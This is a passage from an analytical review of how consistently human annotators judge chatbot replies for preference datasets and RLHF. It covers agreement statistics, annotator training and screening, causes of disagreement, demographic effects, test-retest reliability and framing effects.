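The other 1.5 or so reflects verdicts that form loops across different pairs. A loop can form even when each student ranks A, B and C consistently, because one student may prefer A to B, a second B to C and a third C to A.

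### What the question asks

When annotators are asked a general "which is better?", agreement in recent datasets mostly falls within the range of the early ones. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was 0.503 for reports on law and regulation and 0.348 for those on the arts. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four judgements per pair and compared each annotator with the other three. Agreement was 67.0% overall and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

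A model trained on these labels could exceed the 71.4% that the research-report study treats as a practical upper bound. A model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single expert at least that often, and up to about 83% of the time if every pair were equally contested. It could match a majority vote more often still. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

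Agreement was among the lowest for persuasiveness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators who compared two arguments agreed only 56.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. They didn't agree more often when a model judge had scored the arguments as further apart in quality. Agreement was 58.4% for small gaps, 51.5% for medium ones and 58.3% for large ones, so people may not notice a gap that a model scores as large. The model judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, which is another reason not to treat agreement between two people as the upper limit for a model.

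Annotators usually agree more when the question is narrow. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a reply committed one specified violation, and pairs agreed on 88.9% of 90 cases (kappa 0.76). In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared items on four set criteria and could choose either of two kinds of tie. All three gave the same label to 70 of 100 items (Fleiss' kappa 0.71). Both tasks left less room for personal taste than a general preference question does.

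A developer can sometimes get the same benefit by splitting a broad question in two. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If one reply gives useful but somewhat risky instructions and the other refuses, two people can agree on which is more helpful and which is safer, yet disagree about whether helpfulness or safety matters more. Separate questions remove that source of disagreement, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each answer.

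Experts can disagree even when they have specific criteria. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for "soothe", 0.69 for "reframe" and 0.40 for "endorse", though the last figure has a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.64. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median agreement between experts of 0.53 for empathy and only 0.28 for fluency. The lower figure is odd because fluency sounds more objective than empathy. Perhaps nearly all the messages were fluent, which would leave little variation for the experts to agree about.

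### Nine annotators who almost always agreed

Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, looks quite unlike the other studies. Nine annotators independently scored 300 replies from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.967, and the lowest for any pair was 0.939.

The paper also reports an ICC of 0.996, which is the reliability of all nine annotators' average rating. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.965 for a single annotator, so individual annotators already agreed extremely closely and averaging added very little. This version of the ICC is also lower when some annotators are consistently harsher than others, so they must have used the scale in much the same way.

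The replies probably explain part of the high correlation. They came from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Half of them were 77 characters or shorter. Two fifths answered factual or mathematical questions, where a reply is often plainly right or wrong. If some replies deserve nearly full marks and others nearly none, annotators' scores can differ by several points on each reply and still correlate very highly.

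A rough calculation shows how much the spread in reply quality matters. If reply quality and the annotators' errors both follow bell curves, two annotators whose scores have a correlation of 0.967 would agree on the better of two randomly chosen replies about 92% of the time. If the same annotators made errors of the same size on replies whose quality varied only a fifth as much, their correlation would fall to 0.54 and they would agree on about 68% of pairs, close to the students' rate on SAGE's hard set.

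I'm still not sure that easy replies explain the whole result. A fifth of the tasks involved writing, on which people usually disagree more, and Tiwari reports human agreement only for all 300 replies together. Tiwari also doesn't say who the annotators were or how they were trained. Shared training or a common answer key could have brought their scores closer together.

Other studies that used numerical scores found much less agreement. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the ICC for a single rating was 0.492 to 0.545, depending on the criterion, and only the averaged ratings were acceptably reliable. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025), five experts scored model-written analyses, and the scores varied more between experts than between analyses. Tiwari's figure shows that very high agreement is possible, but a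 developer comparing two good chatbots shouldn't expect it.

### Experts, crowdworkers and developers

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) tested whether the choice of annotators changes the result. It used 400 conversations with four chatbots, each 30 turns long. Forty-six students held the conversations and rated them. Eight other students, 32 crowdworkers with a good track record and three chatbot developers then rated some or all of the same conversations as outside readers. All the groups used the same eight criteria and gave both 1-to-5 scores and pairwise choices. The study covers whole conversations rather than single replies, but few others have given the same material to such different groups.

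The developers agreed with each other most. On the 1-to-5 scores for overall quality, alpha was 0.61 among developers, 0.46 among the outside students and 0.29 among crowdworkers. On pairwise choices about quality, the developers' alpha was a perfect 1.00, but only 11 pairs of conversations had judgements from two developers. Pay doesn't explain the developers' higher agreement, since they earned the same per task as the outside students and less than the crowdworkers.

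Developers also saw larger differences between the chatbots. For grammar, the average gap between two chatbots was 1.10 standard deviations in the developers' scores and 0.43 to 0.58 in the other groups'. Larger gaps are easier to detect, so developers would suit a small study, but Finch and colleagues advise against using them to predict what ordinary users will think. That seems sensible, although the three developers came from one university project, and their scores may reflect that team's habits more than those of developers in general.

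The groups agreed poorly about individual conversations, with alpha rarely above 0.5 between any two of them. They agreed more closely when comparing whole chatbots, especially with 1-to-5 scores. Outside the developer group, their score-based estimates of the gaps between chatbots rarely differed by more than 0.2. Finch and colleagues recommend 1-to-5 scores for this reason. The evidence for scores over pairwise judgements is weaker than it looks, because each group made fewer pairwise judgements, and the noise from a smaller sample makes two groups look further apart.

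Experts don't always agree with one another more than crowdworkers do, and in MultiPref they often disagreed. Studies also differ on whether experts or non-experts agree more with models. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared two groups on 209 pairs of replies, with ties allowed. Highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training matched AI-generated labels 64% of the time, and annotators from the general public matched them 44% of the time. In MultiPref, the model judges were closer to the crowdworkers. "Expert" can mean a specialist in the subject, a chatbot developer or someone who has practised the rating task, and there is no reason to expect these groups to have the same preferences.

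### Training, screening and pay

Training seems to have helped in the summary study. In Ziegler's earlier project, annotators had agreed with researchers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions and paid practice on shared examples, showing them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, answered questions in a chat room, and later fired the weakest performers. Agreement with researchers reached 77%. After the same rough correction for chance as before, agreement rose from 0.17 or 0.28 to 0.54. The tasks and the treatment of indifferent answers had also changed, so training can't explain the whole rise.

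Such training makes annotators agree with the researchers, which is useful if the researchers know what a good summary is. But if the researchers want to learn what the public likes, the training could teach annotators to hide their own preferences.

There is less evidence that screening annotators improves agreement. Ouyang and colleagues selected annotators partly for their ability to spot sensitive content, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same suppliers who had taken no test. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the two groups may have judged replies of different difficulty.

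AlpacaFarm kept 16 of 34 candidates, those who matched the authors on more than 70% of a 25-question test. Someone who flipped coins would pass such a test about 2% of the time. But someone whose long-run agreement was 66% would pass about a third of the time, and someone at 75% would fail about a quarter of the time. A short test can remove people who aren't trying, but it can't reliably distinguish between candidates with similar agreement rates. HREF required candidates to get at least nine of ten easy comparisons right and accepted 16 of 50, but agreement on the real task was only 67.0%.

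Dubois and colleagues paid a median of $21 an hour, and HREF's annotators earned $16. The two studies found similar agreement, but we can infer little from this about the effect of pay, because they also used different replies and counted agreement differently. Neither study varied pay while keeping the rest of the task the same.

Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers who wrote and conversed well, expecting them to judge replies well too. These crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, apparently without checking them, even though their instructions were to reward only honest replies.

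### Attention checks and later exclusions

Researchers include attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, to catch annotators who aren't reading, but these checks can't remove disagreement among annotators who read carefully. All the annotators behind the 56.0% figure for persuasiveness had passed two such checks. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) also used attention checks with 468 crowdworkers, who assessed 900 chatbot replies. When each person's scores were compared with the mean of the others' scores, the average alpha was only 0.320. The researchers suspected that limited knowledge or haste partly explained the low agreement, and when they read the cases where the model judge and the crowdworkers disagreed, they tended to agree with the model.

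Many researchers also remove data after collecting it. The study of chatbots with memory dropped 151 of its 972 main judgements, about 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. These reasons don't depend directly on whether the annotator agreed with other annotators.

Removing people because they disagree is riskier. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, then left out one who agreed with the other five less (0.49) than they agreed among themselves (0.56). This made little difference, since the average over all six would have been about 0.54. But in any group, leaving out whoever agrees least with the others will raise the average. The excluded annotator may have been careless, or may have had a minority taste that some users share.

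It is safer to set rules for excluding annotators in advance and to report agreement with and without those excluded. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping annotators with poor agreement didn't improve their reward model, and that keeping low-confidence labels was better than omitting them.

### Annotators who ask a language model

Some crowdworkers use chatbots to do their tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model when asked to summarise text. Choosing between two replies takes much less effort than writing a summary, so fewer people may use a chatbot for it, but a click also leaves no text for researchers to inspect. We therefore can't infer from this estimate how common the practice is in preference annotation.

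Attention checks do little to catch annotators who use a chatbot, since the chatbot can usually answer them. High agreement doesn't show that annotators made their own judgments either, because those who consult the same model tend to give the same answers.

Suppose that people agree with each other 65% of the time, and that a model also agrees with people 65% of the time. If 30% of annotators copy that model's answers, measured agreement between annotators rises only to about 68%, which would not look suspicious. But if the researchers then use the same model as a judge, it will match the annotators' labels about 76% of the time. The model would seem to agree with people more often than people agree with each other, because some of the labels came from the model itself.

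## Why annotators prefer different replies

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two large datasets to find out why annotators disagree. They concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. Their examples are convincing, but the evidence that preferences explain most disagreements is weak.

### What counts as diverging

The requests in both datasets came mainly from real chatbot users. MultiPref, which Jha used to compare crowdworkers with experts, has about 10,000 comparisons. Four people judged each pair of replies, choosing a winner or a tie and marking any winner as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored both replies in each pair for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Nobody asked them which reply was better, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other,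 treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and any larger gap as a significant one.

By one definition, a pair of replies is "diverging" if annotators preferred opposite replies and at least one of them found their choice significantly better, not just slightly better. For example, if three annotators find reply A slightly better, the pair counts as diverging if the fourth finds reply B significantly better, but not if the fourth finds B only slightly better.

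| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 189, hired through Prolific | about 1,000, hired through Scale AI |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

HelpSteer2 has fewer pairs on which annotators diverge, but more on which they strongly prefer opposite replies. This may be partly due to how a strong preference is defined, since someone who scores two replies 4 and 2 might not have called the first "significantly better" if asked directly.

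Noise alone could produce disagreement rates this high. Suppose every pair has one reply that everybody would prefer on reflection, but each annotator picks it only 70% of the time. Four annotators would then all agree on only about 25% of pairs (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) and make opposite choices on the other 75%. The actual figures are lower, partly because annotators could express ties and because the definition ignores slight disagreements. The argument that annotators differ in taste therefore depends on what the researchers saw when they read the replies.

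### The causes

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset. They could assign several causes to one pair. For example, if one reply is a long list with headings and the other is a short paragraph, both length and format may matter. The shares in each column therefore add up to about 160%.

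| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | The user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply describes such a server, the other shows a command prompt. | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? One reply has 356 words, the other 53. | 38% | 44% |
| Format | One reply compares two styles of hot pot feature by feature, the other gives each style its own heading. | 20% | 32% |
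| Aesthetic taste | Both replies are recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Only one explanation of Schrödinger's cat brings in the Copenhagen interpretation. | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | One reply lists ways to physically discipline a pet, the other rejects the idea. | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | One reply attempts the sum "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", the other says it is impossible to evaluate. | 4% | 4% |
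| Complying or refusing | The user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Both replies challenge a loaded question about Latinos, one more apologetically. | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | A reply to a question about group generators relies on the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding primes. | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer replies on average, but the average doesn't show that some people preferred the 53-word answer.

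Annotators also disagree for reasons that have less to do with their own tastes, such as missing information about the user. The person who wrote the PostgreSQL request presumably knew whether they wanted a description or a simulation, and the person who asked about Schrödinger's cat knew how much physics they could follow. The annotators had to guess, and they might have agreed if the requests had been more detailed.

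The shares also depend on which requests a dataset contains. A fifth of MultiPref's diverging pairs involved two competing refusals, compared with none of HelpSteer2's, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to test harmlessness.

### Is three-quarters of disagreement a matter of taste?

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. The main problem with this figure is that their list has no category for annotators' mistakes, such as skimming the text or clicking the wrong button, because "errors" refers only to errors in the replies. Disagreements caused by these mistakes could be attributed to one of the listed factors instead, since someone who reads two replies to find out why people disagreed will nearly always find a difference between them.

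The researchers also didn't code a comparison group of pairs on which annotators agreed. Replies often differ in length, and if one reply was much longer in 40% of the agreed pairs, then finding the same in 40% of the diverging pairs would be very little evidence that length caused the disagreement.

The researchers were only moderately consistent in coding the causes. When they compared their complete sets of causes, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. The samples were also small. Nearly all the published shares are multiples of 2%, as they would be if they came from the 50 new pairs. If they did, the 38% for verbosity in MultiPref has a 95% interval of about 26% to 52%.

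A separate experiment gives some evidence that annotators' disagreement isn't purely random. Researchers trained models to predict the spread of annotators' answers from the text alone. Given one pair of replies that drew strong preferences on both sides and one that didn't, the best models would identify the more divisive pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. The models couldn't do this if the disagreement came only from random clicks spread evenly over all pairs, so something in the replies must contribute. However, some pairs may simply be harder to judge, which would divide even people with identical tastes.

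Annotators' own explanations, such as "too long", would be more direct evidence than outside coding, though people can misreport their reasons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected written reasons for 44% of the 233,319 comparisons in their Community Alignment dataset. Asking annotators to repeat their judgements would also help, because some may not have had a settled preference.

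Disagreement between annotators matters for automated evaluation, whatever its cause. Reward models trained on majority labels tend to favour one reply about as strongly when annotators preferred different replies as when they agreed, and model judges can behave similarly. In MultiPref, a model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators diverged and 73.1% of those on which they agreed.

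A model judge can penalise a chatbot for following a reasonable policy. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses real user requests and a model judge. In 21 cases, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the complying reply. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred a different reply in five of them. People might well have disagreed about those cases.

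### Errors that annotators miss

Style can also affect whether annotators notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less.

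In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. They checked a subset of the replies themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and more of them in assertive replies. They reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers at least set out to verify the facts, though their checks weren't blind expert judgements, as they partly acknowledge.

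Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't show that a confident tone caused the higher scores. The experiment on missed errors is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the tone deliberately.

Annotators' general impression of a reply's quality seems to influence how they judge its accuracy too. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some replies written for a different request. Annotators were supposed to judge whether the facts were true regardless of the request, yet they marked these replies as less factual.

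The chatbots in that study were much weaker than today's, so its error rates are out of date, but later work suggests the same conclusion. Li and colleagues (2024), cited by Petrova and colleagues, found that people cared more about whether a reply agreed with their views and were less sensitive to errors, while correctness counted for more in the preferences of advanced language models. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors also found errors in 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs they coded.

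A factual error in a reply can raise or lower agreement among annotators, depending on how many of them catch it. If only one annotator checks the claim, that person becomes the dissenter, and a majority vote may discard the only informed rating.

### Whether background predicts ratings

Annotators may also disagree because people from different backgrounds want different things from a chatbot. Most of the evidence concerns offensive or unsafe content, where researchers expected background to matter most.

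Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans to judge whether the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations was safe. The human in each conversation had tried to provoke an unsafe answer. After removing 19 people for poor-quality work, the researchers had 104 judgements of every conversation, far more than the usual three to five. About 60% of judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

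Racial groups can differ widely in which replies they consider unsafe. In one conversation, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The history of racist violence in the United States plausibly explains this gap. But this is a chosen example with small groups, and an approximate 95% interval for the 34-point difference runs from 7 to 60 points.

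Across a larger set of 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found that combinations of annotators' characteristics mattered, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous annotators, for example. The researchers also excluded 31 people after manually reviewing those who disagreed unusually often, gave the same answer repeatedly or worked at an unusual speed. The first criterion is questionable in a study of disagreement, even with manual review.

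The way DICES combines answers may exaggerate differences between individuals. Annotators answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made their overall judgement "unsafe". Someone with a 2% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question would label about 28% of safe conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to separate sincere differences from annotators' errors, poor task design and low-quality items.

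Newer studies suggest that group averages differ, but usually not by much. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, a woman's harm score had a 0.55 probability of being higher than a man's, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White annotators the figure was 0.57, the largest gap among ethnic groups. Both differences were statistically significant, but knowing someone's gender or ethnicity would barely help predict their score.

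Demographic information has been of limited help in predicting individual annotators' answers. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added it to a model that predicted each annotator's toxicity labels, but the model's accuracy didn't improve significantly. According to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), Deng and colleagues found across eight datasets that characteristics such as age, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

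An annotator's background may matter mainly for particular items. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed ratings of harmful language with a statistical model that gave each annotator a separate baseline for strictness. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect by itself. The wording of the text and some combinations of wording and background mattered more. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' scores more than younger ones'. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it can't rule out slight differences between groups. The patterns varied a lot between datasets.

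Age seems to affect ordinary chatbot preferences more than other characteristics do. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models and found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its rank in the whole population by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many lower-ranked models were almost tied, which inflates these differences. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and benefits if developers believe that careful demographic sampling is necessary.

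Demographic groups don't always differ in their average preferences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which action was preferable in each of a set of everyday scenarios, and all the demographic groups chose actions that expressed particular traits at similar rates. These averages could hide differences between groups that go in opposite directions on different scenarios and cancel out.

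People can also seem to agree because the available replies are too similar. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if both candidate replies are secular, annotators' choices can't show that difference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday requests and found that a set of four replies from the same model included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked a model to write four replies with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

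Researchers wrote or selected replies that expressed different values, then had 15,000 people in five countries choose between them. Preferences varied widely within every country, although some of that spread is probably noise. Each person saw about 14 relevant prompts, or roughly seven for each of two value scales if the prompts were evenly divided. Even if people chose at random, a third of them would end up more than 0.15 from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models offer a narrow range of values than that individuals hold firm, opposing ones.

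### Error or information

Dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise, as *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) explains. They collect several labels, keep the majority answer and sometimes discard the most disputed items. HelpSteer2's original release, for example, left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang, Wang and their co-authors had to restore the individual answers before they could study them. This approach is well justified when annotators are careless, because their random answers make real differences between chatbots harder to detect.

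The view often called perspectivism is that researchers should keep individual answers, rather than only the majority answer, because more than one can be legitimate. Its supporters cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked people whether one sentence followed from another and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. If a developer keeps only majority answers, people with minority tastes may get a chatbot that suits them badly. But keeping every answer also keeps careless ones, and researchers can mistake a random click for a minority opinion.

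*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, researchers tried to sort disagreements by hand into four groups: annotators' errors, different answers that were both correct, disagreements that followed automatically from disagreement on an earlier question, and everything else. Many cases were hard to classify because the answers depended on one another.

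The choice between the two approaches should depend on the item. Treating disagreement as error makes most sense when a reply can be checked, as with a sum, a date or an explicit instruction. Even then, a majority vote is a poor substitute for checking, because most annotators may have missed the mistake. In DICES, safety experts called 30% of conversations unsafe that the crowd's majority had called safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts may have noticed dangers that others missed, or they may have applied stricter rules.

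Annotators' individual answers are more useful than a majority vote for judging poems, length and layout, where people may disagree without anyone being wrong. They also matter for content that could hurt one group more than another, because a majority vote could hide the Black annotators' reaction to the lynching conversation. The developer still has to choose what the chatbot will do, but knows who would object. When a request is underspecified, neither method supplies the missing information, and it would be better to ask the user what they meant.

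Disagreement over a single comparison often involves both a difference in taste and a missed mistake. Suppose two annotators compare shopping lists for Dana's dairy-free dinner. One rejects the first list because it includes butter, and the other prefers it because it is better organised. Their votes cancel out as if they had different tastes, although the second annotator may not have noticed the butter. Asking separately whether each list is dairy-free would catch the mistake and still let the annotators disagree about which list is better organised.

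## When annotators contradict their own earlier ratings

Two annotators may disagree because they want different things, but that explanation is less likely when one annotator prefers reply A on Monday and reply B on Thursday. Researchers can look for such reversals by giving the same person the same item twice. How often the two answers match is called test-retest agreement. Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats, so the evidence comes from a few small studies.

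### Ten people after three days

The most direct test is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026. Participants judged pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal details about them. Ten participants judged some pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Approximate 95% interval |
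|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60% to 84% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41% to 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57% to 77% |

These intervals treat the 75 comparisons as unrelated, but the comparisons came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Strong preferences ought to be more stable than slight ones, but this sample is too small to confirm that. The 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from about −7 to 37 points.

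A participant who answered "about the same" the second time counted as not repeating the choice, so some of the 24 mismatches may be milder than a reversal. But some participants may have remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

### What 68% implies about a single answer

Suppose an annotator has a stable preference on every pair, and each answer independently matches it with probability p. Two answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so

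p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68.

This simplifies to p² − p + 0.16 = 0, with solutions 0.8 and 0.2. A value of 0.2 would mean that people usually pick the reply they like less, so p is 0.8. One answer in five would then go against the annotator's own preference. Given the sampling error in the table, p could be from about 0.68 to 0.87.

Two people with identical tastes and the same p would also agree only 68% of the time. Annotators typically agree on single replies 60% to 75% of the time, so inconsistency of this size could produce most of those figures even if annotators had the same tastes. We can't conclude that it does, because the studies behind those figures used different replies and different people.

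The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that preferences don't change in three days, that errors are independent, and that p is the same for every person and pair. The "one in five" figure depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose instead that people always choose their favourite on 36% of pairs and have no preference on the other 64%, where they pick at random. They would still repeat 68% of their answers (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but no answer would go against a preference. Two people with identical tastes would also agree 68% of the time.

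If errors are independent, two people can't agree with each other more often, on average, than they agree with their own earlier ratings of the same items, averaged across the pair. Measuring both is useful because a gap between them suggests that people have different tastes or understand the question differently. The memory study can't provide this comparison because each participant judged replies to their own questions.

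### More stable answers about similarity

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement on a different task. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot replies on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated overall similarity first and, a day later, similarity of meaning and of form. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the two replies swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

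Annotators gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 19 for meaning and 18 for form. No score changed by more than one point. Scores from different annotators were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time, so the annotators seem to have had fairly stable standards that differed from person to person.

Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference because it depends less on what the reader wants. The repeats also came minutes rather than days after the originals, so annotators may have remembered their scores. The study had only 24 repeats per question, which makes it no larger than the memory study.

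### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers often had little correlation. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The pattern of answers can change greatly when a survey offers "I don't know".

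A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever comes to mind. An annotator comparing two dinner menus might think about cost the first time and cooking time the second. Both are valid reasons, but they may lead to different choices. The form of the answer can also affect which option people favor. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971, people chose one bet over another but then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected.

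Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of chatbots on human ratings. They argue that developers should find out whether ratings reflect preferences at all before debating how to combine them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and worry mainly about abstract or value-laden questions, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

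### Order and framing effects

An order effect occurs when an item's position influences whether people choose it. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason.

Order effects can make annotators look more or less consistent. Suppose an annotator has a clear favourite in 70 of 100 pairs and picks the left-hand reply in the other 30. On a retest, the annotator will repeat all 100 choices if the replies keep their positions, but only 70 if they swap places. Randomising positions stops this habit from favouring one chatbot, but the 30 choices still add noise.

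To measure the effect in people, researchers need to show the same person both orders. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes such a design, with 15 pairs of replies for each of 25 instructions and the same 15 pairs in reverse order.

A framing effect occurs when different wording of the same information changes people's answers. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". In preference annotation, the wording of the question or of the item being rated could have this effect. Ghafouri and colleagues tested both in a survey of 15 people. They asked, for example, "How much do you like this answer?" in one version and "How much do you prefer this response?" in another. They also reworded two harmful requests, which moved the average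 harm rating by 17.7 points, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

People may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowdworkers choose the better of two replies and then explain their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the new page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants detected none. One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

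The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary. Participants could no longer see the two replies side by side, and they may have trusted the page or been reluctant to object. Forty percent of them showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment also doesn't measure whether they would make the same choice again. It shows more clearly that an annotator's written explanation can be poor evidence of why they chose a reply.

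### Contradictory scores in PRISM

The first dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined was PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants scored each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds some noise to each person's scores.

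Ghafouri and colleagues counted a participant as inconsistent when they gave two similar items scores at least 15 points apart. They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within an annotator's scores, and they took anything larger to be more than ordinary noise. But if those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation however small the noise is, so a threshold chosen this way will always classify many pairs of scores as inconsistent.

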